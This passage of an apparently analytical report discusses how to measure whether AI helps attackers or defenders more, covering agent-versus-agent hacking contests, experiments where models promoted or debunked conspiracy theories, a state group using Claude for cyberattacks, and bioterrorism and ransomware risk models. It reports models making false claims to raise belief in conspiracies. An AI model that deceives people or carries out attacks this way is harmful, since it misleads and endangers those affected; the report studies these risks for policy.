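With AI, repairs took less time on average and more of them were secure, but fewer passed the functional tests and fewer were finished within the limit. Each difference in the last four rows is only one or two repairs, so any of them could easily be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that AI would make repairs faster but less secure, and they are keeping that hypothesis for the main study.

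The earlier studies of programmers that the paper reviews don't agree either. In one, 47 people who used an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but felt more confident about it. Another, with 58 participants, found only marginal differences, and a third, with 25, found that AI improved security on the harder of two problems. All three used models now several generations old, and most participants were writing new code rather than repairing flaws.

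We can't tell whether AI helps attackers or defenders more by comparing RAND's result for attackers with this pilot. RAND's trial had 157 people and the defenders' pilot had eight, the two studies used different models, and completed attacks and secure repairs aren't measured on the same scale.

AISI has also described using AI models for defence, to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems. Its staff found some that they could fix, and the methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. This is one organisation's experience, with no comparison group, but it suggests that human judgement may still matter more in defence, where people must decide whether an alarm is real and whether a repair will break something else.

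### Contests between attacking and defending agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured attack and defence under the same conditions. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, each lasting 15 minutes, between two teams of AI agents with identical vulnerable machines. One agent on each team defended its own machine while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

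Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases (54.3%), while attacking agents gained initial access in 13 of 46 (28.3%), a significant difference (p = 0.019). But defending agents often broke services while patching, for example by changing unrelated settings. They patched a flaw and kept every service running throughout in only 11 cases (23.9%), and in 7 of those (15.2% of all cases) they also kept the attacker out. Neither of these stricter rates differed significantly from the rate of initial access (p = 0.81 and p = 0.21).

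A successful attack can also be defined more strictly. Attackers captured an ordinary user's file in 6 of 46 cases (13.0%), and a file that only the machine's administrator could read in 1 (2.2%). The table subtracts each attack rate from each defence rate, so a positive number means defence appears to be ahead.

| Defence succeeds if the agent | Attack means initial access | Attack means capturing a user's file | Attack means capturing the administrator's file |
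|---|---|---|---|
| patches a flaw | +26 points | +41 points | +52 points |
| also keeps services running | −4 points | +11 points | +22 points |
| also keeps the attacker out | −13 points | +2 points | +13 points |

The same 23 matches can therefore support a large lead for defence or a modest one for attack. Balassone and colleagues recommend the stricter definitions of defence because a hospital gains little from a patch that shuts down its systems. This is reasonable, but they kept the most lenient definition of attack. The strictest definition of defence also excludes machines that nobody patched and nobody broke into. For defenders who care only about break-ins, 33 of the 46 machines (72%) were safe, mostly because the attackers failed.

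The definition should depend on the harm. A spy who wants to read one file may need only initial access, while a criminal who wants to encrypt a whole network usually needs administrator privileges.

These results also have limits. The 46 teams are not independent, because the two teams in each match faced the same flaws, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched something or neither did. Balassone and colleagues expected that accounting for this pairing would only strengthen their main result, but if we treat each match as one observation, the p-value rises to about 0.03. Defenders began with the administrator's password and attackers with only an address, which is realistic but makes the two jobs unequal. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the time limit cut off long attacks. The paper's first two authors also work for the company that makes the agent software.

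A more basic problem is that none of these rates measures uplift, because everyone in the matches had AI. Suppose human defenders without AI would have patched 50% of the machines in the same time, and human attackers without AI would have broken into 5%. AI would then add 4 percentage points to defence and 23 to attack, even though the defending agents succeeded almost twice as often. Balassone and colleagues present their matches as a challenge to claims that AI favours attackers. The matches show that defending agents can compete with attacking agents for 15 minutes, but they don't show whether AI helped attackers or defenders more.

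### Persuasion in two directions

Harmful and beneficial uses are easier to compare for persuasion because researchers can give one model opposite instructions and measure the results on a single scale. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against them was nearly always the beneficial use.

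In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model debunked it. The two changes did not differ significantly in size (p = 0.23).

The average of the two arms is close to zero, at (13.6 − 12.1)/2 = +0.75 points. As with the invented intrusions, this figure depends on the mix of uses, which here the researchers chose. It is almost useless as a measure of persuasive power, because it would be near zero whether the arms moved belief by 1 point or by 40 in opposite directions. A better measure is the difference between the arms, 25.7 points, or the average movement in the direction the model was told to argue, 12.9 points.

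The opposite effects here come from two treatments, not two subgroups. Dividing the participants by age or politics would not reveal these effects, since the same person could have been moved in either direction, depending on the treatment. Whoever writes the model's instructions is the person who benefits from the capability or misuses it.

Random assignment supports the 25.7-point difference better than its split into a 13.6-point rise and a 12.1-point fall in belief. The experiments had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, because earlier work had found almost no change in such groups. If belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the model's effects would be a 15.6-point rise and a 10.1-point fall, and promotion would look stronger. The experiments also don't measure uplift over existing tools, because no participants read a leaflet or talked to a human campaigner instead.

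#### Later experiments with other models and instructions

The next three experiments tested whether the two directions stay balanced when the model or its instructions change.

| Model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
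| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no clear difference, and the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. An instruction to use only accurate arguments made promotion about two-thirds less effective but left debunking about as effective as before. Promotion weakened partly because the model, under this instruction, failed to promote the theory in 15% of conversations and often argued against it instead. The model was also less persuasive when it did promote the theory.

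It still raised belief somewhat by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately would not catch. When told to promote theories, Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, although Claude made false claims 41% of the time and Gemini 89%.

Unlike the models in the table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied with instructions to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The balance between harmful and beneficial use therefore depends partly on the developer. But a malicious user can switch to one of the other models, all of which mostly complied.

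Although the average effects were similar, debunking produced large shifts more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Costello and colleagues used a causal forest to look for differences between participants across all four experiments. The total swing between promotion and debunking ranged from 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants to 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, so limiting their exposure to AI would protect them from promotion but also deprive them of debunking. Political views were not reliably associated with how far people moved.

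As in the cyber contests, whether promotion or debunking appears to have the larger effect depends on the outcome measured. The fourth experiment asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise quite reached statistical significance. Promotion changed people's beliefs about as much as debunking did, but had much less effect on what they were willing to say in public. The posts were mock posts, so the experiment measured stated intentions.

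Corrections worked well too. After the promotional conversations in the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, however, a chatbot that has misled people will rarely correct itself minutes later.

Participants in the first two experiments rated the promoting model's arguments as better than the debunking model's, but the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments reports the reverse without explaining the conflict, so this secondary finding needs caution. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since studied conspiracy theories about events that are still unfolding. This is a useful test of debunking because a model has less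 settled evidence to cite.

### Attackers or defenders: the dispute over the cyber balance

Cybersecurity experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders once both have it. Invented numbers for an organisation's yearly risk of a break-in help illustrate the disagreement.

| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 20% | 10% |
| Attacker with AI | 50% | 30% |

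In this example, AI raises the attacker's success rate by 30 percentage points against a defender without AI and by 20 points against a defender with it. The defender's AI lowers the risk by 10 points if the attacker has no AI and by 20 points if the attacker does. When both sides adopt AI, the risk rises from 20% to 30%. If the risk with AI on both sides were 15% instead, adoption by both would make the organisation safer, although every attacker would still do better with AI than without it. The dispute is mainly about whether the risk is higher when both sides have AI than when neither does. No published experiment described here has measured all four combinations, and spillovers between organisations would complicate the comparison further.

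In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which reports a consultation of experts, the American National Academies of sciences expect attackers to gain in the near term. Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs to find only one flaw. AI can reduce an attacker's work, such as searching for flaws and writing deceptive messages, to fewer and faster steps. Much of a defender's work is harder to speed up because it involves checking alarms, coordinating teams and installing patches without breaking anything. The National Academies think continuous AI-driven defence and better-designed software could favour defenders in the longer term if investment is sustained.

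The consultation's careful argument is based on how the two jobs differ, not on measurement. The consultation notes that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber capabilities. Balassone and colleagues' matches give the argument some support, because the defending agents had the most difficulty preserving availability.

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that attackers rely mainly on deception and defenders on detection, and that language models are much better at detection. AI lets attackers do more with less, but doesn't necessarily make them better at entering a well-defended system unnoticed. Large organisations have more data for detecting intruders, so he expects the defenders' advantage to grow with the stakes. He calls this an "Automation Gap".

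He supports the theory with evidence of automation up to early 2025 and with three later cases. An AI system called Xbow topped a leaderboard of hackers in June 2025 after submitting nearly 1,000 flaws, many of them fairly basic. A Chinese state-sponsored group then used Anthropic's Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, but broke into only a few. A small group used AI to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government, which took more than 1,000 prompts. Hackers without AI had stolen over 15 times as much a month earlier.

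The cases are weaker evidence than Maschmeyer suggests. Nobody knows how the same groups would have done without AI. He expects AI to help weak attackers, so a small group's success supports his theory, but a state group's failures support it too. He even suggests that better defences could explain the lack of major AI-powered attacks. Anthropic interprets the Chinese campaign differently. The group used no more techniques than medium-risk attackers do, but Anthropic thinks it was dangerous because it used an agent to link the stages of the attack. Anthropic knows more about the campaign than outsiders do, but, as Maschmeyer points out, it also has a commercial reason to stress what its model can do.

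Newer tests undermine one part of his argument, that AI becomes much less useful as tasks get more complex. RAND's agents finished attack chains that nearly everyone in its trial failed to finish, and AISI found no plateau. But the targets in these tests could not detect an intruder or respond, so the tests don't address his central claim about deception. Sperisen and colleagues see the same limitation and call for evaluations with active defenders, because testing only attacks leaves out any benefit to defenders.

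Maschmeyer thinks errors make AI a liability for sophisticated attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but listed unreliability among the reasons the advantage could shift to attackers, who can tolerate failures that defenders can't. Each is probably right about a different kind of attacker. If an AI agent breaks into 10% of its targets, a criminal who tries 30 companies can expect to get into three, whereas a spy who needs one particular ministry has a 90% chance of failing and may also alert the ministry.

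CNAS also warns that if the best models need a lot of computing power, a defender may be unable to afford to run them across every system, while an attacker can concentrate on a few. It adds that fully automated attacks could proceed at machine speed, without the months of planning that have limited cyber operations in war.

The two camps agree more about the near future than their headlines suggest. Maschmeyer expects small organisations to suffer more attacks because they can't afford advanced defences, so even he forecasts opposite effects for different subgroups. His prediction also depends on both sides adopting AI, no new kind of model replacing today's language models, and organisations patching the flaws that AI finds. The National Academies expect attackers to have an advantage because of weaknesses in patching, and the patching figures in the Times Leader suggest that many organisations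 don't yet meet this last condition.

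## How does a study result become an estimate of harm in the world?

The harm that results from a given amount of uplift depends on how many people would attempt the task outside the study, how often they would try, how much damage each success would do, and how much harm other people would prevent with the same capability. For one year, the calculation is

change in expected harm = Σ (actors × attempts per actor × change in success rate × damage per success) − harm that beneficial users prevent,

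where the sum runs over the groups of harmful users, such as novices and organised criminals.

In the invented country with 1,000 intrusions, each of the 100 malicious users adds 1.8 intrusions a year. That would happen if each made 36 attempts a year and AI raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, since 36 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 1.8.

| Term | Value in the example | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 100 | police and intelligence records, expert judgement |
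| Attempts per actor per year | 36 | incident records, expert judgement |
| Change in success rate | +5 percentage points | uplift study |
| Damage per success | 1 unit | insurance claims, surveys of victims |
| Harm that defenders prevent | 200 units | trials of defenders, staggered roll-outs |

A misuse study measures only the change in success rate, and only for participants who stand in for real attackers. Errors in the other terms matter just as much because the terms are multiplied together. With 200 malicious users instead of 100, access adds 360 intrusions and prevents 200, so the net effect changes from 20 fewer intrusions to 160 more. With the original numbers, if each added intrusion does ten times the damage that a prevented one would have done, access causes a net 180 × 10 − 200 = 1,600 units of extra damage. The measured uplift would be 5 points in all three cases.

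The calculation needs a separate estimate for each group because uplift differs between them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors still lack practical skill even with AI's advice, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a modest relative gain could be larger in absolute terms, as with the experts and novices in the four-step attack.

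### Published risk models

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a hypothetical uplift result to estimate deaths. Its model, published by the research organisation GovAI, covers epidemics that one person or a very small group causes with an engineered virus. Righetti supposes that one trial finds AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and that another finds AI helps them write satisfactory attack plans. The table shows some of the model's inputs, without and with AI.

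| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Only the change from 1% to 11% comes from the hypothetical laboratory trial. Righetti chose the other changes by judgement. The model also includes the chance that an attacker fails outside the laboratory, a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

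In the model, the number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. The chance rises less because the biologists, whom Righetti considers the most likely to try, only double their success rate.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, starting from benchmark scores instead of uplift studies. One is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For attacks on small companies by professional groups, their calculation without AI is

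10 groups × 200 attacks per group × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year.

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each term would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Language models playing the role of experts also made estimates, and theirs were the only estimates for the other eight kinds of attack.

| Annual harm | Central estimate | 5th to 95th percentile | Top of range ÷ bottom |
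|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism without AI's help | 2,000 deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 240 |
| Bioterrorism with AI's help | 14,000 deaths | 1,200 to 305,000 | 250 |
| Ransomware with the AI of late 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | 200 |
| Ransomware with AI that solves all the benchmark tasks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion | 100 |

The ransomware rows use the simulated experts' estimates. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates also implied that AI reduces the harm from two of the nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to AI tools misleading attackers and partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed high values and lowered the average. The second reason is unrelated to AI's effect on attackers. The researchers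 advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Righetti calls the bioterrorism figures expected deaths, but the central estimates are medians, and a calculation of expected harm requires the mean. The mean is larger than the median when a few very high values are possible. If the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve, the range of 146 to 35,000 implies a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year, compared with the median of 2,000.

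Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths without AI's help and 8,000 with it, again with very wide ranges. Their agreement with Righetti is mildly reassuring, though reading his estimates may have influenced their own.

The sevenfold increase in risk is probably less uncertain than either total. If people attempt such attacks ten times as often as Righetti estimates, both totals are ten times too low, but their ratio is unchanged. The number of additional deaths, which matters more for a decision, would also be ten times too low.

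### Applying a trial result to other people

Researchers can reweight a trial's result to match another population by averaging the subgroup effects using that population's shares. Suppose 80% of a trial's participants are beginners and 20% are experienced programmers. AI raises success by 2 percentage points among beginners and 12 among programmers, so the trial's average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 points. If 30% of real attackers are beginners and 70% are programmers, the reweighted effect is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9 points.

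This works only if AI helps beginners in the trial as much as it would help beginners among the attackers, and likewise for programmers. Researchers must therefore account for every characteristic that changes AI's effect and differs between volunteers and attackers. The trial must also include every relevant kind of person, and its tasks, models and comparison tools must match those in the real world. Finally, researchers need to know what share of attackers belongs to each group. If half were beginners, the estimate would be 7 points instead of 9.

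Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise because the estimate then relies heavily on a few participants. With 200 people in this trial, the reweighted estimate would be about as precise as one from a sample of 78 people that already had the right mix.

Reweighting a trial's results cannot correct for a motive that none of its participants had. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from 5% to 10%, and attempts are independent. A volunteer who tries once gains 5 percentage points. An attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once without AI and 88% with it, a gain of 24 points. After 200 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly succeed either way, so AI would add nearly nothing. A trial of people less determined than attackers can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much AI helps attackers.

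### People drawn in, spillovers and adoption

AI may lead people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have tried. A trial can't measure this if researchers assign the task to everyone. Suppose the 100 malicious users make 72 attempts each with AI, instead of 36, and their success rate still rises from 5% to 10%. Their intrusions rise from 180 to 720, so AI adds 540 instead of 180. After subtracting the 200 that defenders prevent, the country has 340 more intrusions. When AI changes several terms, the analyst has to multiply all the terms using their values with AI, do the same with their values without AI, and subtract the second result from the first.

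Righetti allows for this effect by doubling the attempt rate for everyone except the biologists, reasoning that people are more willing to try when they expect to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead treats the attempts that AI adds as a fraction of existing attempts and gives them their own success rate. It warns that the number of attacks may come to depend on AI capabilities rather than the number of attackers. With Exploit_agent, for example, one operator can attack many sites without doing the work for each. Attempts per attacker were never the largest driver of change in risk in Murray and colleagues' study, partly because the simulated experts expected attackers to lack the necessary infrastructure. That judgement now looks doubtful for automated attacks on websites.

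Access also has spillovers, or effects on other people, such as the repair that everyone received because of Ana's report. Suppose repairs by the country's defenders prevent another 100 intrusions at organisations without access, while one malicious user shares a tool that lets 50 more attackers add 1.8 intrusions each, or 90 in total. The original calculation leaves out both of these effects.

Criminal markets make such spillovers common. Murray and colleagues describe groups that steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs. Most of the damage happens after the sale, so a study of how AI helps the thieves would miss it unless researchers also modelled the buyers. Murray and colleagues did so only roughly, and for one possible use of the passwords.

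The result also depends on how quickly each side adopts AI. If all the malicious users but only a quarter of the defenders adopt it in the first year, the country has 180 − 50 = 130 more intrusions. If everyone has adopted it by the second year, the country has 20 fewer intrusions a year from then on, and needs six and a half years to offset the 130 extra from the first year.

Murray and colleagues left new AI defences out of their models, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their figures therefore can't show AI's net effect on cybercrime. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) also expected attackers to benefit first. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, they found that AI had influenced attack more than defence, and that defenders rarely used it to prioritise and repair flaws. Project Glasswing and other defensive programmes have since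 given defenders more capable AI models, so the finding may no longer hold.

### Rare events and total damage

A few rare events can account for most of the expected damage. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million, but a record of 500 attacks has a 61% chance of containing no billion-dollar attack. An analyst using a record without one would estimate the average at $100,000, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

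If AI makes ordinary attacks 50% more common and leaves the rare ones unchanged, expected damage rises by about 5%. If AI instead doubles the frequency of the rare attacks, expected damage rises by about 91%, but the total number of attacks barely changes, so counting incidents would make this increase in harm look negligible.

For epidemics, Righetti compared several estimates based mostly on historical outbreaks and found that most implied an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people reduced the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. The ransomware model doesn't treat extreme losses separately, and Murray and colleagues think treating them separately would improve it.

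Some of the most damaging possible events have never happened. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid would mean a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid, so past damage is little help in estimating how likely such an attack is.

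Analysts can report the probability of a very large loss as well as the average. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports both for data-destroying worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. It surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite attack code. In that scenario, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures are judgements about a hypothetical capability, and they come from a pilot survey.

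### Baselines that already include AI

The "boiling frog" problem also affects trials, which can miss the small gain from each new model even when the gains add up to a large one. Suppose novices succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI, and each new model raises that rate by a fifth. Their success rate would be 6% with the first model and about 21% with the eighth. A trial would need about 8,100 people per group to reliably detect the first increase, but only about 62 per group to detect the difference between the eighth model and no AI.

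A developer could therefore test each model against its predecessor, find no significant uplift in any of eight tests, and miss a cumulative fourfold increase. Also testing each model against a fixed reference point would reveal the increase, but Paskov and colleagues point out that an outdated baseline may no longer reflect realistic conditions.

Damage figures can have the same problem. Murray and colleagues' baseline is meant to describe attackers who use little or no AI, but it relies partly on ransomware surveys from 2024 and 2025, when attackers already had chatbots. If AI had already increased ransomware damage, the model understates AI's total effect.

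The baseline also determines how much uplift it takes to reach a limit set in dollars. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate a worldwide baseline partly to calculate the AI uplift needed to add $1 billion or $10 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a legal benchmark of $1 billion and tests three possible baselines. Adding $1 billion takes a 1% increase if existing damage is $100 billion, 0.2% if it is $500 billion, and 0.1% if it is $1 trillion. No uplift study of ordinary size could detect such small changes.

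### Evidence from real-world use

AI developers' reports on misuse of their models describe people with real motives and real victims, which no trial can provide. Anthropic's account of the Chinese state-sponsored campaign, for example, showed that an attacker would let an AI agent do most of the work. But a developer sees only its own services, so it largely misses attackers who run open models on their own computers. It can report only the misuse it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish. Known cases probably also overrepresent careless operators. Google, for example, found exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet.

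These reports can establish that a kind of misuse happens, but not how often. If a developer improved its detection from 10% of cases to 20%, the number of cases it found would double even if misuse hadn't changed.

Incident data cover more attackers but rarely show what AI contributed. Guo and colleagues found that most reports describe an attack's final impact but not the steps that led to it. They cite studies showing that social engineering, in which attackers deceive people into helping them, rose 135% after ChatGPT became popular, and that voice phishing rose 260%. Those increases are consistent with AI helping attackers, but other changes over the same period could explain them.

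Published losses are also unrepresentative. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million paid by Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by a law firm in 2026. Murray and colleagues assumed an average ransom of only $165,000 per successful attack on a small company, because they estimated that 70% of victims pay nothing. An analyst who used the famous cases to estimate losses from ordinary attacks would greatly overestimate the damage.

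Other records leave out most attempts. Righetti notes that only about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin occurred in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Police may not publicise the plots they stop, and abandoned plots may go unnoticed.

Real-world totals can still test a risk model that predicts a large change. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a model needs review if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures don't move. Smaller effects, such as a 10% increase due to AI, are much harder to check because yearly figures can swing by far more than that. In one industry survey that the ransomware study cites, the average cost of recovering from an attack rose by about half from 2023 to 2024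 and then fell by almost half the next year.

No attack is known to have caused an engineered epidemic, but this sets only a high upper limit on the risk. Thirty years without an attack would be compatible with an annual probability of nearly 10%, so we can't use the record to distinguish Righetti's 0.15% from his 1%.

Staggered releases offer better evidence about cause and effect if the organisations with early access resemble those still waiting, but the companies selected for Project Glasswing may differ from the rest. Comparing how break-ins change over time in each group can remove the effect of differences that stay constant, as long as both groups would have followed the same trend without early access.

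Spillovers can distort even a fair comparison. Suppose 10% of organisations suffer a break-in each year before the release. The rate then falls to 6% among those with access and to 8% among those waiting for it, because the first group's discoveries lead to repairs that everyone installs. If nothing else has changed, the release has lowered the risk by 4 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second. Comparing the groups would show a benefit of only 2 points for those with access and none for those waiting.

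## Which effect should decide whether a capability is released or restricted?

People can agree on every estimate of a capability's effects and still disagree about whether to release it. In the hypothetical country with 1,000 intrusions, access lets 10,000 defenders prevent 200 intrusions a year and lets 100 malicious users add 180, a net reduction of 20. A government that wants the fewest intrusions would allow the release, while one that refuses to equip criminals would forbid it. Others would ask what criminals can already do with existing tools, or would try to give the capability only to defenders.

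### Deciding by the net effect

The best argument for deciding by the net effect is that withholding a capability also causes harm. If the country bans it, organisations suffer 200 intrusions that defenders could have prevented with it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, come close to this position. They want decision-makers to estimate the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which compares the misuse that a restriction prevents with the legitimate use it hinders.

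The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit of legitimate use, including effects on third parties:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average benefit per use).

If we count each person with access as one use or misuse and treat all intrusions as equally bad, the ratio of harm from misuse to benefit from legitimate use is (100 ÷ 10,000) × (1.8 ÷ 0.02) = 0.9.

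The targetedness ratio describes a particular restriction:

targetedness ratio = % reduction in harm from misuse ÷ % reduction in benefit from use.

Anderljung and Hazell's written definition inverts this fraction, but in their equation and later discussion a high ratio is good, which fits only the version above. The ratio is high if the restriction catches misuse much more often than legitimate use, or if it affects the misuse it catches more than the legitimate use it catches.

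Suppose a safeguard cuts misuse by 80% and defensive use by 5%. Its targetedness ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16. Multiplying this by the value ratio of 0.9 gives 14.4, so the safeguard stops 14.4 intrusions for each one it allows by obstructing defenders (144 ÷ 10). A restriction does more good than harm if this product is above 1.

| Option | Prevented by defenders | Added by malicious users | Net intrusions prevented |
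|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted release | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Release with the safeguard | 190 | 36 | 154 |

An analyst who knew only that unrestricted release prevents 20 intrusions would correctly prefer it to a ban but would have no reason to look for the third option, which prevents almost eight times as many. Finding that option requires separate figures for defenders and malicious users.

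The product of the two ratios shows whether a safeguard is worth having, but to choose between safeguards, we have to compare their net effects. A stricter safeguard that cut misuse by 95% and defensive use by 10% would have a lower product, 8.55, yet it would prevent 171 intrusions overall instead of 154.

The main objection to this rule is that nobody can accurately estimate the net effect before a release. In the published models of bioterrorism and ransomware, the top of each range was at least 100 times the bottom. But the same decision can be right across a wide range of estimates. If the safeguard works as described, release with the safeguard is better than unrestricted release whenever the value ratio is above about 0.06, and better than a ban whenever the ratio is below 4.75. If each added intrusion did five times the damage of a prevented one, the value ratio would be 4.5. Unrestricted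 release would then be much worse than a ban, but release with the safeguard would still be slightly better than a ban.

Anderljung and Hazell consider more than their ratios. They think capability restrictions are blunt, because a developer rarely knows what someone will do with a model's answer, and they often prefer later measures, such as content moderation or prosecution. They think restrictions are justified when those later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large and a targeted restriction exists. Predicting new toxins is one of their examples, because chemical attacks are hard to defend against and a developer could filter out highly toxic compounds while approving exceptions for researchers working on countermeasures. Phishing emails are a harder case because they can look just like marketing.

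### Can benefits to some people offset severe harm to others?

Some organisations escape an intrusion, and different ones suffer the extra intrusions. This makes no difference to a utilitarian, for whom only the total matters. Many other philosophers object that nobody experiences the total. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in great pain under equipment at a television station. Colleagues can free the technician only by interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thought they should do so at once, however many viewers there are, because small pleasures for many people don't add up to a justification for one person's agony.

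Scanlon's case is a strong objection to releasing a model that makes office work slightly easier for millions of people but also helps someone start an epidemic. The objection is weaker in the intrusion example because the harms on both sides are the same kind. If every organisation in the country were equally likely to be a victim, the release would lower each organisation's risk by 2%, and each would have a reason to accept it in advance.

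They would not all have that reason if the effects fell unevenly. Suppose large companies and small ones each suffer 500 intrusions at first. If the defenders all work for large companies and the extra attacks all hit small ones, intrusions fall to 300 at the large companies and rise to 680 at the small ones. The small companies could fairly complain that they are being harmed so that others can be protected. A government could compensate them for stolen money, but nobody can compensate a patient who dies because a hospital's computers stopped working.

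Many moral views also distinguish between equipping an attacker and failing to help a defender. Malicious users commit the 180 intrusions, but the developer supplied the means and could foresee the result. Someone who takes this distinction seriously might reject a release that enabled 180 intrusions even though it prevented 200.

The safeguard makes part of this dispute unnecessary. A benefit can justify a harm only if we can't get the benefit without the harm. With the safeguard, the country can keep 190 of the 200 prevented intrusions while avoiding 144 of the 180 added ones, so keeping those 190 can't justify allowing the 144. Even a utilitarian should therefore reject unrestricted release here, and people who oppose all offsetting can still object only to the remaining 36 added intrusions.

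### Deciding by a threshold

The leading developers' safety frameworks set danger levels that a model may not reach without adequate safeguards, whatever its benefits. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, developers mostly assess whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, materially improves their plans and helps them succeed reliably. Amazon's version covers attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

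OpenAI defines Critical, its highest cyber level, by what a model can do rather than how much it helps a particular group. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to reach this level.

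The case for thresholds is strongest for catastrophes. A developer can test whether novices write better weapons plans with a model's help, but it can't measure the benefits of a general-purpose model before people use it, and it has a commercial reason to be optimistic about them. A limit set in advance is harder to dismiss. It also prevents many small benefits from outweighing severe harm to some people.

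Critics reply that a rule which ignores benefits can allow more harm than it prevents. Suppose the invented country forbids any capability that lets a malicious user carry out more than one extra intrusion a year. The capability adds 1.8, so the country would have to forbid it even if defenders could use it to prevent 2,000 intrusions.

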